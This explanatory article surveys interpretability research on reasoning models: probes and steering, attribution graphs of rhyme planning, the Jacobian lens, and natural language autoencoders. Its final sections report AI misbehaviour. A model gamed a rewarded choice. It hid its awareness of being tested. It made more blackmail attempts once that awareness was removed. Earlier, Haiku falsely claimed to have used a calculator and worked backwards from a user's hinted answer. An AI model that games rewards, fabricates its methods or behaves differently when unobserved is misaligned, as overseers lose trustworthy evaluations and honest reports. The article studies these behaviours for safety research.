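In October 2026, Nwadike and colleagues tested whether pushing a model's activation towards "right track" helps when the activation indicates that the model is on the wrong track. They used ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown number game, and trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch on written searches, in which the word BACK marks a return to an earlier set of numbers. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the steps in a search might be to multiply 6 by 75, go back, multiply 10 by 50 to get 500, and subtract 75.

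A program can label every step by checking whether the remaining numbers can still reach the target. The paper's example of a dead end, 6 × 75 = 450, is wrong, because 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) equals the target, 425. The mistake may be only in this example and not in the program.

Early in a trace, probes predicted well above chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Some of this rise is expected, because by then the trace shows how the search has gone. The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of direction: the probe's weights, the difference between average activations, and a direction optimized to make correct answers more likely.

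| Direction, in selected tests on 256 problems | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 3 | 7 |
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Optimized direction | 5 | 3 |

They tried many layers, positions and strengths, and none gave a consistent improvement. Steering repeatedly changed more answers but mostly made them worse.

This model's activations indicate whether it is on the right track, but the researchers found no way to improve its reasoning by changing them. Recognizing a dead end doesn't identify which numbers to combine instead, and adding the same direction on every problem can't supply a different move for each. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information, which could still help determine when it writes BACK. Steering did change how often the model went back, but this didn't improve its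 answers. The model is also tiny and was trained to imitate a search program, so larger models may behave differently.

### Tracing self-verification to particular parts

Removing a component during ordinary traces is a better test of what normally causes a behavior than adding a direction. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed components from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on Countdown with DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe. The training made the model's traces very regular. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it tries one combination after another and follows each with a verdict, either "(not 28)" or "(this works)", so the researchers could find the exact point at which it was about to accept or reject an attempt.

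Linear probes predicted the model's verdict on its own attempts with over 90% accuracy at most layers, and adding a probe's weights to the activations could make the model accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one. Researchers also used the probes to find feed-forward weights in the later layers that promote words such as "success" or Chinese words for "failed". Switching off the weights linked to success made the model less certain, but it usually still accepted correct attempts.

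They then looked at the attention heads, the separate parts of each attention update that bring in information from earlier tokens. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when an attempt was correct. In tests on 300 problems the model had originally solved, switching off all 33 almost always stopped it from accepting correct solutions. It would reach the target, mark the attempt as wrong and keep searching. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect.

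The evidence points to a sequence like this for the attempt 40 × 14 / 20:

1. The model writes the result, 28.
2. Attention heads in the earlier layers bring in the target, also 28, from the prompt.
3. This activates feed-forward weights in the later layers that stand for success.
4. The model writes "(this works)".

Switching off the three heads reduced the activity of most of the success weights to around zero or below, which supports the link between steps 2 and 3. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to identifying what normally causes the behaviour, because the test removes something the model was already using and the behaviour fails in the expected way.

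The three heads in layer 17 are only part of the mechanism, since other ways of ranking the heads gave different small groups that also disabled verification when switched off. The researchers chose candidates by what they expected the task to require, whereas attribution graphs, a method used to study how models plan words, trace connections through the network more broadly.

The mechanism was also less concentrated in a more general model. When the researchers switched off 351 of the 1,920 heads in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the model usually rejected the correct solution at first but then recovered, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It evidently had another way to check its answer. Countdown is also an unusually easy case, because the prompt contains the number a correct answer must match. The prompt for the counting problem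 doesn't contain 47, so a model would have to detect the double counting in some other way.

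## Tracing how a model plans words it has not yet written

When a model checks an answer in Countdown, its attention heads bring in a number already in the prompt. Planning is harder to find because the activations would have to represent a word that isn't in the text yet. The clearest evidence comes from short, artificial tasks, mostly writing rhymes, where researchers know roughly which word to look for and where it should appear.

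### Two conditions for latent planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is engaged in latent planning only if a representation inside it meets two conditions. The representation must cause a particular word or idea to appear later, which they call forward planning. It must also shape the text before that word or idea so that it fits, which they call backward planning. For example, suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". A representation of "accountant" that is already present at "is" meets both conditions if it causes the model to write "accountant" and to precede it with "an" instead of "a".

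A model could end a line of verse with the right word without having planned it, by writing most of the line before choosing a rhyme. Predicting later words from the model's internal activations with a probe doesn't prove planning either. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the numbers to come, but continuing the series takes no planning.

Even a representation that causes a later word may not be a plan. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital, so the representation does not meet the second condition.

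Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the two conditions into a test. A case counts as planning only if suppressing the representation changes the next token, changes at least one other token on the way to the planned one, and removes the planned token from the output. They leave a case undecided if the planned token already appears in the prompt or if the suppression produces nonsense.

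### How to build an attribution graph

Researchers have to find a representation before they can suppress it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed for finding representations. The method builds an attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model influence one another as the model produces one token in response to one prompt.

1. Train a readable replacement for the feed-forward parts of the model. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. The replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, uses features instead, which are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognizable idea, such as rabbits.
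2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns, and add error terms to make up the difference between the replacement's updates and the real ones. The result now matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the graph by removing the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
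5. Label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them most, and group those with similar roles.
6. Alter the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In step 1, the transcoder calculates its features at layer ℓ from the activation x(ℓ) and uses them to predict the feed-forward update:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

predicted update at layer ℓ = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

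E and D are matrices learned in training, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the updates of all later layers, which keeps the graphs short. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes having many features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and on average 235 were active on each token.

The influence in step 3 is a simple product:

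influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

Suppose a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, so it contributes 2 to the "rabbit" feature's input. A "carrot" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.9, and an error term contributes 0.4. The total input is 3.3, and the graph explains all of it except the 0.4 from the error term.

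Step 6 is necessary because the replacement may reach the same output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement for a small research model. Without error terms, its top prediction matched the original's in only about half of their test cases. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. The graphs predicted fairly well which features would respond when the researchers switched off another feature, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But the replacement diverged further from the original as the effects of a change passed through more layers.

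### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Haiku writes a rhyming couplet (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, March 2025). They supplied a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

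The researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons. They then altered the candidates at the line break.

| Change at the line break | How the second line ended |
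|---|---|
| None | "like a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "a powerful habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", and add "green" | "green", in a sensible line that no longer rhymed |

The same changes had no effect at other tokens. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" led Haiku to end the line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

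This result meets both conditions, since altering the representation changed the last word and the words leading up to it. The graph also came from an unedited run, which is some evidence that the "rabbit" features caused the word in normal operation. The suppression is less natural, because the researchers pushed the features to negative values instead of only switching them off.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the transcoder missed the others, or Haiku doesn't always plan its rhymes. In at least one other task, Haiku seems to have produced a word without representing it first. Asked to join the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", it wrote "BOMB", but the graph showed only separate features for the letters, each adding to the probability of "BOMB". About 10% of the time it would have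 written something like "BOMBO" instead.

### Working backwards from a user's hint

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. Without a hint in the prompt, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku then gave the cosine as a number beginning with 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, which would give about 3.78. In the graph, the 4 from the hint and the 5 from the coming multiplication fed into features for 4 / 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the stated cosine away from 0.8.

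When the researchers varied the hint on the cosine problem, Haiku's written steps consistently led to whatever answer the user had suggested. When the problem required the square root of 0.64 instead, Haiku calculated the root of 64 correctly every time and reached the right answer regardless of the hint.

The graph gives an account of how the hint changed a particular written step, which a comparison of answers with and without the hint does not. It doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The target was also in the prompt, so under Nainani and colleagues' rules this case would count as undecided. It is good evidence that Haiku worked backwards from an answer, but not that it set its own goal, as it did with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would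 find.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Later studies looked for planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen built graphs for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used prompts like the one about financial records, in which the form of one word depends on the next.

The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle two sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time. The smaller models sometimes erred even when they had found the planned word. In a similar task about counting dogs, models could work out that one dog was left but still write "there are 1 dog".

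The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Doing the same to randomly chosen features didn't help. The changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and needs no plan.

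A simpler explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same kind of planning appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is unlikely to be a stored phrase. But the planned word comes right after the word it influences, much closer than in Haiku's couplet.

### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models first lines from a set of 985 couplets. The largest model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, the graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect that a line is about to end led the model to attend to the first line and bring in the rhyming sound.

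To test for planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the new rhyme features still boosted, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original wording as after the altered wording. In a small minority of couplets, larger models had features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". The models seem to use these features to plan a short phrase rather than a whole line.

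In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues came to a more positive conclusion. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the average difference between activations for two groups of rhymes. This method needs no transcoder, and they applied it to only one token at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

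The researchers measured backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the model tends to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light" even without the first line, the words before the rhyme already lead towards it. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Subject matter could explain some of this, since a first line about bad weather may lead to a second line that suits "rain". But lines steered towards a new rhyme did about as well as unsteered ones, even though their first lines had been written for a different rhyme.

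In all 23 models, steering at the end of a question also changed how often the answers used "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is "a universal mechanism" in models with 1 billion or more parameters.

### Is the plan at the line break?

In Haiku, the candidate rhymes were at the line break, after the first line's rhyme word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same pattern in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activation at the line break. The advantage of these probes over probes trained on the next token grew with model size in all three families, rising from 11 to 38 percentage points in Gemma-3.

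They then tested whether the models use this information. Two prompts might be identical except that the first line ends in "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. The researchers copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results when they copied activations from every layer.

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
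|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, copying the rhyme word's activation stopped affecting the rhyme, and copying the line break's activation began to affect it. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break. The other models used the rhyme word itself throughout the second line, even though probes could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest of them. This is strong evidence that a successful probe doesn't show that a model is planning, though the experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

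### How common and how distant is planning?

| Study | Effect on the later rhyme | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Moderate in the larger Qwen-3 models | The words changed but did not make the new rhyme more likely |
| Maar and colleagues | Strong in nearly all 23 models | The words made the intended rhyme more likely than chance |
| Ma and Rui | Strong at the rhyme word in most models, but at the line break only in Gemma-3 27B | Not measured |

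The studies agree that evidence of planning is stronger in larger models. Their findings about the line break are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues could steer most models only at the rhyme word, and steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

Researchers disagree mainly about what counts as a plan. Making the activation at "fright" resemble the one at "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt. The model would then rhyme with "fear" even if it didn't think of a rhyming word until the end of the line. Changing the rhyme this way is therefore weak evidence of planning, and Maar and colleagues' case depends mostly on the words before the rhyme.

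The two studies tested those words differently. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line suits its rhyme better than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an altered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. If a model prepares for the rhyme only slightly, in the last few words, its line could pass the first test and fail the second. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information forward. These heads usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line, which is consistent with the late rhyme search that Hanna and Ameisen saw in Qwen-3.

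Open models often seem to prepare words shortly before writing them, but rarely seem to plan a whole line from its first word. Nainani and colleagues tested the carrot couplet on Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes, but no feature met their conditions for a plan. Features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined only when the model was about to write "habit".

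The same small model did sometimes plan in code. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, the model had to write a "1" to select that element. A feature for that "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The base model also planned, but less effectively, so instruction tuning seems to have improved an existing ability.

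### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. The largest gap is that the graphs don't show why the model attends to one part of the text over another. If a model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph may show only that the model copied the letter from beside the right option. The graph omits the most interesting step, identifying 1945 as correct, because the features responsible act by directing attention.

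The work is also slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A reasoning trace can contain thousands of words, and each graph explains only one token.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a task that researchers had already explained by another method. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The graph showed relevant features, including some that favour larger numbers, but it was messier than the earlier explanation. One of the most influential features favoured years above 60 whatever the starting year, and Goodfire couldn't fully explain why. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may have added some irrelevant ones.

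Outsiders now have better tools, such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images. Human experts still work out the final explanation from each graph. Training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model can take days on an expensive processor, according to Maar and colleagues, so few open models have one.

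### From one word to a long solution

Planning a solution requires working out a series of steps that depend on one another, rather than choosing a single word in advance, as in a rhyme. To show that a model had planned "3 and 7" while it wrote "Try 5 and 5" in the earlier number problem, researchers would have to suppress "3 and 7" in its activations and see the failed attempt change. None of the rhyme studies ran a test like this on a reasoning trace.

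Probes suggest that models represent little of what they will write later in a trace. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), the right token was among the probes' top five predictions more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Probes could predict further ahead only in tasks whose traces follow a regular pattern, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, which can be predicted without a plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that the signal weakens sharply with distance, though it strengthens as the model writes more.

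In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many dependent steps a model can work out without writing them down. Their puzzle is a map with several equally long branches from one starting point. Given the end of one branch, the model must immediately name the first stop on that branch, so it has to trace the whole branch internally.

| Model | Longest branch on which it did better than chance |
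|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Models trained to write out their steps solved branches of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Without writing out steps, models trained directly on six to eight steps never beat chance, but the best models trained on five steps could then handle up to eight. Models seem to have more trouble discovering the unwritten method than carrying it out. Earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues found that small transformers could manage at least 15 steps if their training mixed easy and hard cases.

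Reinforcement learning might encourage longer plans. During pretraining, a model always continues from the correct text, so one that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes, but they didn't test this. Newer models may also exceed the seven steps that GPT-5.4 managed. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on chains of lookups suggests this, although following a chain forwards may be easier than finding the right branch.

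## Translating internal states into words

An investigator using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for, and an attribution graph can take hours of expert work for a single token. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation into words without either requirement. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a short description. Anthropic tested both mainly on its closed Claude models, but outsiders can use them on open-weight models.

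### From an activation to a list of words

The simplest way to read a middle layer is to treat it as if it were the last one. This is the logit lens, which applies the network's normal output step to an earlier activation:

logit lens readout = softmax(W · LN(h(ℓ))).

The method works only if the middle layer represents a word in much the same way as the last layer does. That is roughly true near the end of the network, but in earlier layers the readouts often make no sense.

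*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced the J-lens to correct for this difference.

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer and a token.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in that token's activation would change the final activations of that token and every later one. This table of effects is a Jacobian.
3. Do the same for many tokens in 1,000 texts, and average the tables into one matrix, J(ℓ).
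4. To read a new activation, multiply it by J(ℓ) and decode the result as before:

J-lens readout = softmax(W · LN(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))).

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the output step scores "ant" by the first and "spider" by the second. A middle layer might store the two numbers in the opposite order. The logit lens would then decode the activation (1, 3) as "spider", while the J-lens would use the average effects to swap the numbers and decode it as "ant".

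Averaging effects over many texts separates a general tendency to say a word from a tendency limited to certain texts. For example, a small change to the model's internal state might make "spider" more likely in nearly every text but "8" more likely only in texts about legs. The average keeps most of the effect on "spider" and little of the effect on "8".

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the fact that the J-lens includes later tokens. For example, after "Michael Jordan", a model may already represent "basketball", even though that word is unlikely to come next. The review also reports that the J-lens seems to work well when fitted on only ten 128-token prompts.

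### What the J-space is

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. An activation is in the J-space if it is a sum of non-negative multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The J-space is therefore not a subspace in the usual mathematical sense. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so the directions together can span the whole activation space. If the J-space included every combination of them, nothing would be outside it. For example, if three directions lie in a flat plane and only one can be used at a time, the J-space is three rays from the centre, and most of the plane is outside it.

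The boundary of the J-space is partly a choice, because a higher limit enlarges the space, and the researchers call the limit somewhat arbitrary. They based it on how many directions improved the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions did, which was typically about 25. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts contained meaningful words from about 38% of the way through the layers. In about the last 8% of layers, they switched to the word the model was about to write.

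### Silent steps that change the answer

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout of the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this word to reach its answer, they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap exchanges the amounts of the two directions and leaves everything else alone, so an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

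The same swap, repeated on 50 questions that each required an unwritten intermediate fact, made the matching answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate fact, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model used the fact before it had the answer. This weakens the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer.

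The researchers also represented each intermediate fact without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split this average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only about 10% to 15% of the average's variation.

| What they swapped, on 90 questions | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the average inside the J-space | 61% |
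| Part outside the J-space | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space therefore had most of the effect, and much of the remaining effect also passed through the J-space.

Some examples involved more than one silent step. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. Sonnet 4.5 could also calculate while writing about something else. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the readout.

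The J-lens also found a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already appeared in the readout at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". This altered both the rhyme and the word before it, as the test for latent planning requires.

Swaps worked less reliably when the same concept had to serve several purposes. In one example, replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with.

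A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. With a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and the famous author it chose. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" appeared about as often in the readout for that task.

### Removing the J-space

The researchers tested which tasks need the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to write next, so that the test affected its reasoning more than its choice of output. This removed only the strongest contents of the J-space.

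| Task for Sonnet 4.5 | Result after removal |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment or grammar | Close to normal, even at the strongest setting |
| Questions with an unwritten intermediate fact | From nearly perfect to near zero at the strongest setting |
| Summaries, translation, analogies, trivia, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets | Well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5 |
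| Grade-school mathematics | Much smaller loss when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

Writing out the steps made up for much of the mathematical ability the model lost when the J-space was removed, which fits the earlier evidence that a written trace serves as working memory.

The line between tasks that need the J-space and those that don't is less clear than some summaries suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts as something that doesn't involve the J-space, yet removing the J-space badly hurt performance on trivia questions. The paper also suggests defining "automatic" processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space. That makes it true by definition that automatic tasks survive the removal, so the claim is little help in predicting which tasks will.

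### Objections and outside tests

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain shares selected information among many specialized systems. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version in which information enters the workspace through a sudden amplification called ignition. This version also relies on signals that travel back and forth between brain regions, whereas a transformer sends information only forward within a single forward pass.

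The researchers looked for something like ignition by blending the input representations of two country names. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network it settled close to one country or the other. They acknowledge that this may not match ignition in the brain, and that they found no clearly separate specialized systems. The evidence that an unwritten fact can change an answer doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain. Anthropic takes no position on whether any of this involves conscious experience.

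*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and reports reproducing the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. It also considers a simpler explanation for some of the swap results, that "France" and "Paris" may share a general direction for French things. Intermediate facts take effect earlier than answers in Claude, which is evidence against this explanation. But in some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate fact, so those cases don't rule it out.

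The reviewer also expects the lens to miss concepts and produce false positives. The lens can identify only single tokens, and many models split numbers into digits. In the counting problem from earlier sections, such a model could represent 47 without a J-lens direction for it. Errors matter more for interventions than for reading, because a swap also adds whatever noise the direction contains.

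Later versions try to reduce that noise. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and gives little or no weight to groups with poor readouts. In their tests, it identified intermediate results more reliably than the original lens. The advantage may not extend to every model, since the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens in an attempt on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

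### From an activation to a description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe more than single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study.

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, without seeing the original text.
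2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference between the rebuilt and original activations.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller difference.

The quality of the reconstruction is

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation / average squared error when always guessing the mean activation).

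If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

When trained from scratch, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This made the descriptions readable, but may also have taught the verbalizer to write plausible guesses.

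The researchers tested the NLAs on five tasks in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, Opus 4.6's score rose only from 83% to 86%.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not its statements are true. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. When the researchers deleted individual statements, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but false statements related to the text also helped. False statements about the text remained common throughout training and did not clearly decline as reconstruction improved.

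A description can also score well while omitting something important. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, yet it strongly affects silent reasoning. In principle, a description could miss a part of that size and still score 0.9.

The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of a code.

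The verbalizer might add reasoning of its own, and this is harder to rule out. It is a full language model, so if an activation reveals both a question and its answer, the verbalizer could invent steps that connect them. When open models answer competition problems without written steps, their NLAs' descriptions sometimes contain a relevant formula or value, but rarely a coherent solution.

The researchers therefore give more weight to general themes and to statements that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They also checked their main cases with other methods.

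| Behaviour of Opus 4.6 | What the descriptions suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English message in Russian | It had taken the user for a native Russian speaker | Training data included English translations of prompts with answers left in the original language |
| It answered 491 when a rigged calculator returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before using the tool | An attribution graph showed that it attended more strongly to its earlier result |
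| It ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme at the line break | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steering with the difference changed the rhyme about half the time |
| It gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It had noticed that the system prompt rewarded even numbers | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common |

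The last case is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit changed the choice of number without mentioning odd numbers as the desired answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, meaning that the model took a situation to be a test. If a model behaves better when it expects a test, good test results may not predict how it behaves with real users.

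In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic researchers generated descriptions of a model's internal states at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description clearly referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. They flagged 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

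Because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a response, even rare false alarms can inflate the rate. If each description had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, the method would wrongly flag about 40% of responses. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes that many false alarms unlikely, but the 26% rate still doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time.

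Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed as expected. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic gave an equal or lower rate on all 11 evaluations tested, though several of the differences could be due to chance. The method also missed cases in a blackmail test, where it flagged fewer responses than the number that openly called the scenario a test, probably because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

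The J-lens provides evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a related blackmail test with Sonnet 4.5, in which "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout before the model answered. Removing the directions for these and similar words reduced open mentions of a test from 71% to 3% and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 responses. The model still refused in most cases, so awareness of the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

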